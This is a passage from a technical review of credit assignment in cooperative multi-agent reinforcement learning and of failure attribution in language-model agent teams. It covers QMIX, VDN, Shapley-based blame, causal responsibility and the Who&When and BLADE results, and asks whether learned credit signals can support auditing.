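| 3s5z_vs_3s6z | 38 | 87 | 16 | 55 |

The remedy raised the win rate in ten of the twelve comparisons, sometimes by a lot. Part of the gain may come from tuning, since Liu and colleagues tried eight weights for the extra loss and used different ones on different maps. But tuning alone seems unlikely to explain a rise from 38% to 87%.

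None of this makes the credits accurate. If the mixer swapped the credits of agents 1 and 2 throughout every episode, and their identity vectors swapped too, the extra loss would be the same, because it only measures whether each agent's credits are recognisable. A constant difference in scale is enough to make them recognisable, and rescaling one agent's utilities could in principle produce that difference without changing any joint value.

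The objective makes credits less accurate when agents contribute equally. If two agents have identical credits, the fraction in the formula is 1/2 and the loss is $\log 2$, about 0.69. Any consistent difference between their credits lets the loss fall towards 0. The symmetry axiom requires equal credit for two Colossi that do equal work, but this objective pushes their credits apart.

Distinguishable credits also don't fully explain the better play. Liu and colleagues tried a simpler objective that predicts an agent's identity directly from its credits. It did about as well as their method on the two easier maps, but much worse on corridor and 3s5z_vs_3s6z. They suggest that distinct credits help agents explore different strategies. This could plausibly help training even if the credits don't measure individual contributions.

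### Weights written by a language model

Li, Jiang and colleagues (2025), in *QLLM*, went further and removed the learned mixer. They asked a language model, DeepSeek-R1, to write a function that computes each agent's weight from the state:

$$Q_{\text{tot}} = \sum_i f_i(s)\,Q_i + f_b(s)$$

One copy of the model writes three candidate functions. The program runs each once and sends any error messages back for correction. A second copy then picks the function that best fits the description of the task, and the cycle repeats for three rounds. The chosen function stays fixed while the agents' utilities train in the usual way. Neither copy receives information about how well a team plays with the function.

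Teams trained this way did better than teams with learned mixers, including QMIX and QPLEX, in foraging, football, particle games and two StarCraft battles. In the StarCraft battles, their training steps also took 35% less time than QMIX's. They also did better in a navigation task with 15 and 25 agents, where the learned mixers got much worse.

One could take this as support for the contribution reading, on the grounds that a language model can identify which agents matter and weight them accordingly. The prompts did contain tactical advice, which for StarCraft was to give dead units a weight of 0 and to favour units that keep their distance while attacking. The choice of function also mattered. With a function from a single unchecked attempt by the model, teams did only slightly better than QMIX in the StarCraft battles, and clearly worse than with the full procedure.

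Li and colleagues print only one function in full, and it is evidence against learned credits tracking contributions. It is for a football drill in which three attackers and a goalkeeper play against a defender and a goalkeeper. They say it gives high credit to a player who carries the ball in a scoring position, but the code misreads the state. According to the prompt, the first of three possession entries is 1 when *nobody* has the ball, but the code treats it as meaning "my team has the ball". To find out which player has the ball, the code reads four entries that the prompt labels invalid.

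The intended function would give a player carrying the ball at a distance of 0.3 from the goal more than 99% of the total weight. The printed function instead treats that player's team as defending and bases the weights only on each player's distance from the ball. With four players, every weight then always lies between 0.11 and 0.48.

If the printed code is what ran, a team with these weights still outperformed teams with learned ones. The function is sensible in one respect, since it gives the highest weight to the player nearest the ball. But 0.99 and 0.48 can't both be the ball carrier's share, and the function doesn't do what its explanation describes. The agents' utilities can adapt to any fixed weights, for instance by doubling when a weight is halved. Good results therefore can't validate the weights, whether a network learned them or a language model wrote them.

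### Randomising the agent with the highest score

Win rates test credits only indirectly. A direct test is to interfere with a high-credit agent and check whether this hurts the team more than interfering with another agent. Chen, Wang and colleagues (2024) ran a test of this kind in *Understanding Individual Agent Importance in Multi-Agent System via Counterfactual Reasoning*, using seven tasks from StarCraft, football and particle games, with 500 episodes per experiment.

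At each step, a scoring method picks the most important agent, and that agent takes a random action while the others play normally. If $R_o$ is the team's ordinary episode reward and $R_e$ the reward after this interference, the change is $|R_e - R_o|$. Chen and colleagues divide it by the change when they pick the agent at random, $R_r$ being the reward in that case:

$$\text{fidelity} = \frac{|R_e - R_o|}{|R_r - R_o|}$$

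Value decomposition, one of the existing methods tested, bases an agent's importance on learned values such as QMIX's. A method that scores 1 finds important agents no better than chance. In the largest task, the StarCraft battle with 27 marines, value decomposition and the other two existing methods scored close to or below 1.

Chen and colleagues' method, EMAI, did better in every task. It trains a second agent for each team member to decide when to replace that member's action with a random one. These second agents earn a bonus for each replacement but must keep the team's reward close to its usual level, so they learn not to replace important agents' actions. Although they train with a QMIX-style mixer, their rewards come from actual interventions on the team, so their choices reflect what happens when an agent's action changes.

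EMAI's lead is unsurprising, because Chen and colleagues trained it on nearly the same intervention that the test uses. The comparison with chance is more informative, and results from two practical uses of the scores are consistent with it. The researchers first added noise to the observations of the agent with the highest score. In the 27-marine battle, this reduced the team's reward by 0.35 when they chose the agent using learned values and by 1.41 when they used EMAI. They also tried replacing the chosen agent's action with one from a successful episode. In a football counterattack, this raised the reward by 1.44 when they used EMAI and lowered it by 0.63 when they used learned values.

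These results count against using learned values to find the agent that matters most at a given moment. They are less decisive about other ways of interpreting learned credit. It is unclear from the description of the value-based method whether it compared utility levels or the gaps between an agent's utilities, and there is a theoretical basis only for using the gaps to measure contributions. The test also didn't rank agents by gradient credit.

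A random action is also a questionable default. Suppose agent 2 in the separate game had a third option, breaking something, which would lower the team outcome by 20. Compared with idling, its work adds 2, and a random choice among working, idling and breaking would average −6. Randomising agent 2 would therefore lower the outcome by 8. The test would rank agent 2 above agent 1, whose work adds 6, because of damage that agent 2 never does in normal play.

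### Teams with known individual rewards

Some simulators record which agent earned each reward but show the learners only the total. Mahjoub and colleagues used two of them to validate their measure, the average difference reward, which compares the team's reward with what it would have been if the agent had done nothing. In level-based foraging, agents collect food, and some items require several agents with a high enough combined level. In the other simulator, robots fetch shelves in a warehouse.

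For four agents trained by VDN, the measure correlated strongly with both the hidden individual rewards and the Shapley values. It usually ranked the agents in the same order as the hidden rewards, though Shapley values did so somewhat more consistently. In a second test, the researchers fixed three agents' levels at 1, 2 and 3, so the third should contribute most. The measure ranked them correctly for teams trained by VDN, QMIX and two policy-gradient methods.

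Mahjoub and colleagues came close to testing whether learned utilities track contributions. Their study included trained VDN and QMIX teams, along with hidden individual rewards, difference rewards and Shapley values, but it did not compare the utilities inside the trained networks with any of those three measures. Their results show that intervening on a trained team can reveal which agents contributed, but not whether the networks had already learned this.

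They also found that identical units can contribute very different amounts. In a StarCraft-style battle with several unit types, the marines split into groups that differed in importance. According to earlier research they cite, the best strategy there requires some marines to die early. Giving all the marines equal credit would be wrong in such a team.

Hidden individual rewards are also an imperfect standard. In Checkers, a player that eats a lemon to clear a path loses individual reward but helps the team. A utility that ranked this player highly could correctly reflect its contribution despite its lower individual reward. A good test would need interventions as well as hidden rewards.

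### Other scores for trained teams

Several other methods also compute scores after training. They can work with any team, however it learned, so they could serve as standards for judging learned credits. These methods vary a lot in how well they have been validated.

MACIE replaces an agent with a random policy and measures the change in the outcome, with optional Shapley values to account for interactions. *MACIE* (Weinberg, 2025) tests the method on four small tasks with two or three agents and 90 episodes in total. The agents followed hand-made policies with set skill levels. In a grid game with two agents, the method correctly scored the more skilled agent higher, at 5.33 against 4.87. This is a sensible check because the researcher controlled the skill levels, but it covers only one pair of agents.

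The other results are hard to rely on. One part of the paper gives all three agents in a navigation task negative scores, between −6.60 and −10.46, meaning random agents would have done better. Another part describes the same amounts as improvements over random play. The scores for traffic lights are negative in the results and positive in the discussion. MACIE also offers no evidence about learned credits, since Weinberg did not run QMIX and only estimated its running time from published results.

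*Understanding Action Effects through Instrumental Empowerment in Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (Selmonaj, Štrupl and colleagues, 2025) scores agents without using rewards. Its method measures how one agent's action changes what its teammates are likely to do next. If a teammate is equally likely to go left or right, its uncertainty is 1 bit. If agent 1 then opens a gate on the left and the teammate becomes 90% likely to go left, the uncertainty falls to 0.47 bits, and agent 1 gets credit for the 0.53-bit reduction. The method averages such effects over random orders in which the agents might act. A second score measures whether agents would choose similarly in each other's positions.

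In a foraging task where all the agents must surround the same apple, actions that made teammates more certain also raised the value predicted by the critic, as hoped, over 500 episodes. In a game of tag, also over 500 episodes, predators did better when they kept their teammates' options open, so good actions made teammates less certain. In football, over 50 episodes, an action's effect on teammates' certainty matched the critic's predicted value only loosely. A user would therefore need to know the task well to tell whether a high score is good or bad.

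Selmonaj and colleagues checked their scores against the critic's predictions, which are also learned. The scores and predictions would still agree if both failed to reflect an agent's real effect on the team. The paper doesn't compare the scores with the effect of removing an agent or with known individual rewards.

### The missing comparison

None of these studies compares the utilities, utility gaps and gradient credits of trained VDN or QMIX teams with known contributions. There is also little evidence about agreement between training runs beyond the ten NA²Q models described earlier.

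The experiment is feasible with existing tools. Foraging with three agents at levels 1, 2 and 3 would be a good starting point, because the simulator provides individual rewards and three agents form only eight coalitions. Foraging also has a "do nothing" action, which is a natural baseline for measuring each agent's utility gap.

1. Train VDN, QMIX and QPLEX on the team reward alone, with at least ten random starts each. Repeat some runs with the irrelevant changes suggested earlier, such as a second "do nothing" action.
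2. Choose a fixed set of recorded situations and compute every network's utility levels, utility gaps and gradient credits in them. Using the same situations for all networks separates differences in credit from differences in play.
3. In copies of the simulator, replace one agent's action with "do nothing" and play on to the end many times. The average loss includes delayed effects, which a single step's reward would miss.
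4. Run all eight coalitions from the start of an episode to get exact Shapley values. *Collective eXplainable AI* notes that Shapley values describe a player's average contribution and can't explain a single action, so these belong with credits averaged over whole episodes.
5. Compare the learned numbers with the measured ones in two ways, once for each agent over time and once between agents at the same moment.

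The fifth step matters because the theory makes different predictions for the two comparisons. VDN's utility gaps should track the measured losses fairly well where the agents' efforts add up, but changing the starting values could change how its utility levels rank the agents. The theory does not guarantee that either QMIX's gaps or its levels will match the losses, so any match would have to come from how training happens to work.

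Two changes would make the test harder to pass by accident. One is to require the credits to do better than simple baselines, such as the distance to the nearest food or an independent learner's predictions. The other is to add agents that the team doesn't need. *The challenge of redundancy on multi-agent value factorisation* (2023) considers teams with more agents than they need to move a piano. It cites the idea that VDN and QMIX do badly with many redundant agents because a disproportionate share of the credit goes to a few of them. If the team loses nothing in the simulator when a particular agent idles, that agent's utility gap should be close to 0 in every training run.

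## Whether credit signals can support blame and auditing

An overseer might want to use trained utilities after a team fails, even though nobody has yet compared them with known contributions. Suppose two warehouse robots trained by VDN collide and drop their loads. The overseer has a log of what each robot saw and did, and can run the robots' networks on it to recover each robot's utility at each step. This takes very little computation, whereas rerunning the collision with one robot replaced would take a simulator and many runs.

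### Three obstacles

A utility is a forecast made at the moment of decision from only what one robot had seen, so it doesn't record what happened next. If robot 2 was hidden behind a shelf, robot 1's utility for driving into the aisle may have stayed high until the collision, because that move had usually led to a delivery.

The temporal-difference error does reflect the collision. Suppose the utilities just before the collision were 6 and 4, the team lost 5 points for it, and the best next utilities were 1 each. With $\gamma = 0.9$, the target is $-5 + 0.9 \times 2 = -3.2$ and the error is $-3.2 - 10 = -13.2$. An error this large shows when things went worse than predicted, but there is only one error for the whole team. It can also come long after the mistake, such as robot 1 blocking the aisle ten steps earlier.

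An agent's own utilities also can't show that it chose badly. Trained agents normally take the action with the highest utility, so no alternative scores higher. In the two-room game, for example, VDN's first agent chose the worse room because its utilities ranked that room first, so comparing those utilities would not reveal the mistake.

A signal that works well for training may divide credit in a way that no standard of responsibility supports, because training only needs to move each agent towards better actions, and many signals do that. COMA's advantage, for example, gives a dependable agent almost no credit, and the size of a difference reward depends on the default chosen for comparison.

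### Properties that blame should have

Triantafyllou, Singla and Radanovic (2021), in *On Blame Attribution for Accountable Multi-Agent Sequential Decision Making*, start from what a fair allocation of blame should look like. They say explicitly that their aim is to evaluate agents, not to help them learn. They consider teams whose agents all see the full state, and they measure a team's failure by its shortfall, the difference between the best expected return $J(\pi^*)$ and the return $J(\pi^b)$ of the policies the agents actually followed:

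$$\Delta = J(\pi^*) - J(\pi^b), \qquad \Delta_S = \max_{\pi_S} J(\pi_S,\pi^b_{-S}) - J(\pi^b)$$

The second quantity, $\Delta_S$, is the improvement that the agents in $S$ could have made by changing their own policies while everyone else carried on as before. A blame method turns these numbers into a score for each agent. Triantafyllou and colleagues want the scores to have as many of these properties as possible:

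- Validity: total blame is no more than the shortfall.
- Efficiency, symmetry and invariance: the blame versions of the Shapley value's efficiency, symmetry and dummy-player axioms, with the shortfall as the total to divide.
- Rationality: no group gets more blame than the improvement it could have made.
- Contribution monotonicity: blame depends only on what an agent's change would add to each group's improvement, and never falls when those amounts rise.
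- Performance monotonicity: an agent that switches to a policy with an equal or higher team return, while its teammates stay the same, does not get more blame.

The Shapley value has all of these properties except rationality and performance monotonicity, so it can penalise better performance. Suppose two agents could earn 8 by carrying a table together, but agent 2 never lifts. Agent 1 can either lift alone, which earns nothing, or do a small job by itself, which earns 3 whatever agent 2 does.

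| Agent 1's choice | Team earns | Agent 1's Shapley blame | Agent 2's Shapley blame |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lifts alone | 0 | 1.5 | 6.5 |
| Does the small job | 3 | 2.5 | 2.5 |

Agent 1 responds as well as it can to a bad partner by switching to the small job, yet its blame rises and the partner's falls by more than half. After the switch, neither agent can improve the outcome alone, so the Shapley value splits the remaining shortfall of 5 equally.

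The same problem appeared in an experiment by Triantafyllou and colleagues. Two agents steer one figure across a grid with hazards. Agent 2 can override agent 1's moves for a penalty, and it plans its overrides using a model of how reliable agent 1 is. The team does best when this model is correct, so agent 2 should get the least blame then. Under the Shapley and Banzhaf values, agent 2 didn't get the least blame when its model was correct, so it could have lowered its blame by planning with a wrong model of agent 1.

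One alternative is to blame each agent for $\Delta_i$, the improvement it could have made alone. This marginal contribution method passed the grid test. In the table example, it lowers agent 1's blame from 3 to 0 when agent 1 does the small job.

Triantafyllou and colleagues prove that no method can have every property on the list, because efficiency, symmetry, invariance and performance monotonicity are incompatible. The joint game shows why. Suppose agent 2 idles. If agent 1 works, only agent 2 needs to change, so invariance gives agent 1 no blame. If agent 1 idles too, both need to change, so symmetry and efficiency give each a blame of 4. But the team earns 0 either way, so performance monotonicity requires agent 1's blame to be the same in both cases.

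I would expect many auditors to side with the Shapley value here.

It distinguishes the agent that took part in the task from the one that didn't, whereas agent 1's assessment under performance monotonicity depends only on what it earned with its actual partner.

The Banzhaf value's weakness is that it can hand out more blame than there is failure. In another of the experiments, four agents each choose between two levels at every step, and the team is rewarded only if enough of them choose the lower one. All four always choose the upper level. The methods' formulas give these totals, as a percentage of the shortfall:

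| Agents needed on the lower level | Marginal contribution | Shapley | Banzhaf | Average participation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 400 | 100 | 50 | 100 |
| 2 | 0 | 100 | 150 | 73 |
| 3 | 0 | 100 | 150 | 33 |
| 4 | 0 | 100 | 50 | 7 |

When two agents must change, the Banzhaf value assigns one and a half times the actual shortfall. Marginal contribution assigns the whole shortfall to every agent when any one of them could have fixed it, and assigns no blame when fixing it takes two. Average participation, Triantafyllou and colleagues' own method, splits the improvement each group could have made equally among the members whose change could ever matter, then averages over all groups. It never assigns too much blame in total and satisfies a weaker form of performance monotonicity, but it leaves most of the shortfall unassigned when many agents had to change together.

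An overseer who has only logs must also estimate the agents' policies. For this case, Triantafyllou and colleagues add the requirement that uncertainty about the policies must never increase an agent's blame. They call it Blackstone consistency, after the jurist who held that letting ten guilty people escape is better than punishing one innocent person. In their experiments, using the best estimate of the policies typically broke this rule. Taking the lowest blame over all plausible policies satisfied it, but assigned less blame as the uncertainty grew, and marginal contribution soon assigned none. They conclude that no single method is best.

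### The cause of one failure

These scores concern a team's average performance, while an investigation usually concerns one event. *Actual Causality and Responsibility Attribution in Decentralized Partially Observable Markov Decision Processes* (Triantafyllou, Singla and Radanovic, 2022) is about which actions caused a particular outcome. The basic tool is the but-for test, in which an action is a cause if the outcome would not have happened without it. If both agents idle in the substitute game, each one's idling passes the test. If both idle in the joint game, neither one's idling passes alone, and only the two together count as a cause.

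The test gets harder to apply when agents react to each other. In one example, a bodyguard puts an antidote in a victim's coffee, and an assassin who sees this responds by adding poison. A leading definition of causation, by Joseph Halpern, counts the antidote as a cause of the victim's survival, because the victim would have died if the coffee had contained the poison but not the antidote. But without the antidote, the assassin would not have added the poison, and the victim would have survived anyway.

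Triantafyllou and colleagues propose a definition of a cause that accounts for what each agent knew when it acted. They compared it with earlier definitions in a version of the card game Goofspiel where the agents take 12 actions in total. Most games had at least 13 causes, since a cause can be a set of actions. Halpern's definition violated one of their conditions for at least two of the 12 actions in most games, and the but-for test did so for at least three. Correcting for such problems changed the agents' responsibility by a combined maximum of 50% to 112%, depending on the scoring method. So even with a complete simulator, an agent's share of responsibility depends heavily on the definition of a cause.

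Chance makes it harder to tell whether a different action would have succeeded. Suppose two actions each succeed half the time, and an agent tries the first and fails. If one hidden coin decides both actions, the second would have failed too. If the coin makes one succeed exactly when the other fails, the second would have succeeded. Both accounts fit the same success rates, so they can't be told apart with any amount of ordinary data. Triantafyllou and colleagues have to assume a particular kind of causal model to get an answer. Training fits a utility to average returns, so the utility can't show whether the second action would have succeeded.

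Mu and Najib (2026), in *Counterfactual Reasoning for Causal Responsibility Attribution in Probabilistic Multi-Agent Systems*, avoid this question by working with probabilities instead of single events. In their example, two self-driving cars approach a snowy junction and neither brakes, so they crash. Had they braked, car 1 would have failed to stop with probability 0.2 and car 2 with probability 0.6. A coalition's value is the probability of a crash if its members act as they did and everyone else does their best to prevent it. That gives 1 for both cars, 0.6 for car 1, 0.2 for car 2 and 0.12 for the empty coalition. The cars' Shapley values are

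$$\tfrac{1}{2}(0.6-0.12)+\tfrac{1}{2}(1-0.2)=0.64 \quad\text{and}\quad \tfrac{1}{2}(0.2-0.12)+\tfrac{1}{2}(1-0.6)=0.24$$

They sum to 0.88, because a crash would have had a probability of 0.12 even with both cars braking.

The cars behaved identically, but car 1 has more responsibility because it had the better chance of stopping. This makes sense as a judgement about the moment at the junction. By the same formula, if car 2 had no working brakes, its responsibility would be 0 and car 1's would be 0.8. The formula doesn't cover whether car 2 should have been on the road.

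An agent's responsibility also depends on how the failure is worded, so an auditor could halve an agent's share by describing the failure more generally. Suppose agent 1 leaves the north door open and agent 2 leaves the south door open. Agent 1's responsibility is 1 for the outcome "the north door is open" but one half for "at least one door is open". Mu and Najib claim to prove that broadening an avoidable outcome never lowers an agent's responsibility, but this case is a counterexample. Their proof assumes that raising every coalition's value raises every Shapley value, which is false.

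### Credit in teams of language models

Teams of language models usually have no learned per-agent utilities. Yang, Mallick and colleagues (2025), in *Who Gets the Reward & Who Gets the Blame?*, explain that methods like VDN and QMIX rely on situations and actions that recur, while language models produce long texts that rarely repeat. Most work instead computes credit from the finished run, but *Agent Q-Mix* applies QMIX's mixer to such teams.

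*Who Deserves the Reward?* (2026) introduces a training method of this kind, called SHARP. A planner splits a question into subtasks, and workers carry them out using tools such as web search. The planner and workers are copies of one model with different instructions. Each receives a mixture of three rewards: whether the final answer was correct, whether its own tool calls were valid, and a marginal credit. For worker $m$ in run $\tau$, the marginal credit is

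$$\text{credit}_m = R(\tau) - R(\tau^{\setminus m})$$

where $R$ is 1 for a correct final answer and 0 otherwise, and $\tau^{\setminus m}$ is the run with that worker's contribution masked.

The method's name refers to the Shapley value, but the method computes only one of the marginal contributions that the Shapley value averages, the one where the worker joins last. Like a difference reward, it therefore gives 0 to both workers when they find the same essential fact.

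The planner's credit is the average of its workers' credits, with negative ones counted as 0, times a constant, so it can never be negative. In a failed run, $R(\tau)$ is 0, so each worker's credit is either 0 or −1, and the planner's is 0. An overseer who used these credits to assign blame for a failure could blame a worker but never the planner, even if a bad plan had caused the failure.

One of the paper's cases shows that a credit can be a poor guide to fault. The question was which party held the governorship of Virginia in 1781. A worker reported that the governor was Thomas Jefferson and that no formal parties existed yet, and the team answered accordingly. When the worker was masked, the planner answered "Democratic-Republican". The paper classes the worker as harmful, which by its definition means the second answer matched the answer key. The worker was right about the history but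 got a negative credit because the question had a false premise.

SHARP's credits are useful as a training signal. Its average score on four question-answering benchmarks was 32.56, compared with 30.81 for a similar planner-and-worker method that gives every agent the same reward. The share of useful workers, those with positive credit, rose from 11.03% to 12.96%, and the share of harmful ones fell from 5.48% to 4.40%. More than 80% of workers still had a credit of 0, which could mean that they did nothing useful or that something else in the run compensated for them. Computing credits for every worker raised the training time per batch from about 684 to 1,345 seconds.

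Yang and colleagues (not the group behind Q-value Path Decomposition) treat successes and failures differently. After a success, they would divide the score among the agents by Shapley value. To estimate what a coalition would have achieved, they replay the record up to a missing agent's first turn, then let the remaining agents write new messages while a fixed stand-in replaces the missing one. After a failure, the score is 0, so the credits would have to sum to 0, and blaming one agent would require crediting another. They therefore look for the first message that took the run off track, and judge later messages by whether they tried to repair the damage.

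This is a sensible reason to separate blame from credit, but their search has a flaw. They propose to find the first error by repeatedly halving the record, which works only if a run that has gone wrong stays wrong. Suppose a run of eight messages goes wrong at the third, recovers at the fourth and fails for good at the sixth. The search checks the fourth message, sees no problem there, and ends at the sixth, although the first error by their definition was the third. The sixth may well be the more useful answer for an investigator. The paper is purely theoretical, so it has no results on how often the search's answer differs from the first error.

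### Finding the responsible agent in failure logs

Separate research uses language models to read the log of a failed run and identify the agent responsible. *Which Agent Causes Task Failures and When?* (2025) introduced the Who&When benchmark for this. Its two standard measures are the share of failures in which a method identifies the same agent as the human label and the share in which it identifies the same step. *Seeing the Whole Elephant* (2026) also uses these measures. In the original tests, a model that read the whole log at once identified the right agent 51% to 55% of the time.

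*BLADE* (Guo, Long and Zhang, 2026) reports the strongest recent results. Its method first estimates which earlier messages each step relied on. It then checks whether the agent used that information correctly, which separates agents that introduce an error from those that pass it on. In one case, a program correctly identified Braintree and Honolulu as the two US presidents' birthplaces farthest apart, but a later agent misread this as Honolulu and Quincy. The method bases its final judgement on these checks and the whole log.

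Guo and colleagues tested eight methods on 1,228 failed runs. Some failures occurred naturally, and in others researchers had inserted an error. The table compares BLADE with reading the whole log at once. Both used the same underlying model and had no access to the correct answers. Figures are percentages.

| Failed runs | Whole log, agent | Whole log, step | BLADE, agent | BLADE, step |
|---|---|---|---|---|
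| Natural, hand-built team | 50.0 | 24.1 | 58.6 | 31.0 |
| Natural, automatically built teams | 64.3 | 50.0 | 66.7 | 54.0 |
| Inserted, Magentic-One | 80.4 | 78.7 | 84.0 | 80.9 |
| Inserted, DyLAN | 59.9 | 52.6 | 59.2 | 56.6 |
| Inserted, MetaGPT | 46.9 | 54.3 | 65.4 | 65.4 |
| Average | 60.3 | 52.0 | 66.8 | 57.6 |

On average, the best method names the wrong agent in a third of failures. The hand-built team in the first row is based on Magentic-One, the system in the third row, yet BLADE found the right step in only 31% of the team's natural failures, compared with 81% of the inserted ones. Inserted errors may be easier to spot, so the results on natural failures are a better guide to what an overseer could expect.

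Finding an error is also easier than finding the decisive one. Of the decisions that BLADE flagged as introducing an error, 59.5% were the decisive step in the Magentic-One runs with inserted errors, compared with only 11.9% in the natural failures.

The labels are part of the difficulty. The benchmark calls an error decisive if correcting it would have turned the failure into a success, and labels only the earliest such error. An agent that makes a later, equally decisive error is therefore not labelled for it. If two errors would each have caused the failure on their own, correcting one may not be enough, and neither fits the definition. *Rethinking Failure Attribution in Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) challenges the assumption that a failure has one determinate culprit. It finds that language models do the task well when the scoring allows for several perspectives and researchers sample many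 judgements from the model. This is encouraging for diagnosis, but a problem for anyone who needs to identify a single responsible agent.

The nearest thing to a ready-made credit for language models comes from Oh, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Neglected Free Lunch from Post-training*. They compare two versions of a model, one from before reinforcement learning and one from after it, and score a step by how much more probable the later version finds it:

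$$A(s,a) = \beta \log \frac{\pi(a \mid s)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(a \mid s)}$$

Here $\pi$ is the trained model, $\pi_{\text{ref}}$ the earlier version and $\beta$ a constant. If training has reached its optimum, this score measures how good the action is relative to the value of the situation. The step with the lowest score is taken as the decisive error in a Who&When log. On the hand-built team's failures, this method performed almost as well as a model trained specifically for the task.

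The score has a milder version of the problem with an agent's own utilities. Its average over the trained model's own choices can never be negative, because that average is a standard measure of how far apart the two versions are. A model's own behaviour will therefore tend to score as progress. One remedy is to score the runs with a different model. When Oh and colleagues used a small Gemma model to score the runs of two Qwen models, the scores ranked a successful run above a failed one about 75% of the time for one Qwen model and 73% for the other.

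### What each use would need

An overseer might use a credit signal to decide when to look closer, to rank the agents, or to support a finding of fault. The signal must meet very different requirements for each use.

| | Prompt to look closer | Ranking of agents | Finding of fault |
|---|---|---|---|
| Utility levels | Sudden changes may help | No | No |
| Utility gaps | Close calls may help | Only for usual importance, in a sum with suitable data | Only as evidence of what the agent could foresee |
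| Gradient credits | Little reason to expect it | No | No |
| Replayed interventions | Yes, but costly | Yes, for a stated default | Needed, but not enough |

A signal that prompts an audit can be wrong fairly often and still save time, provided that it finds trouble more often than a random check would. A sudden fall in an agent's utility could be useful even though the absolute level is arbitrary, and so could a very small gap in utility between the agent's best two actions, which marks a close decision. The low cost of these signals is less of an advantage than it seems, at least for language models. Guo and colleagues estimate that BLADE cost about $1.90 for all 1,228 failures.

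Ranking agents requires numbers that are comparable between them. Utility levels and gradient credits aren't, because solutions that fit equally well can order the agents differently. VDN's gaps can be comparable if the data meet the conditions described earlier, and they could then show whose work usually matters most. But an investigation needs to find who did harm, and the gaps can't show that. A trained agent takes its highest-utility action, so its gap over "do nothing" is never negative.

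Replayed interventions can show harm because they measure what happens when an agent acts differently, but they need enough runs. If a team succeeds 50% of the time as it is and 60% of the time with one agent replaced, it takes about 200 runs of each version to distinguish the difference from chance with reasonable confidence. SHARP bases its credit on one masked run, which is enough for a training signal that averages over thousands of questions but is weak evidence about a single failure.

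Finding an agent at fault requires causal evidence, such as a replay, and a standard for what the agent should have done. Replacing robot 1 might have prevented the collision even if robot 1 followed every rule and could not have seen robot 2. Triantafyllou and colleagues note that their 2021 scores are based only on outcomes, and that one could instead ask whether an agent followed a set of rules. BLADE's checks are closer to that approach because they compare each step with its sources and the task's requirements.

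Utilities could have a small role here because they are forecasts. Triantafyllou and colleagues (2022) mention an earlier distinction between responsibility, which depends on what an agent caused, and blame, which also depends on what it believed. Under VDN's conditions, the difference between an agent's utilities for two actions estimates how much the team's return would differ between them, given what the agent had seen. If robot 1's utilities for driving on and waiting were almost equal, the overseer would have some evidence that waiting looked nearly as good at the time. The overseer would still have to replay the collision to find out whether waiting would have prevented it.
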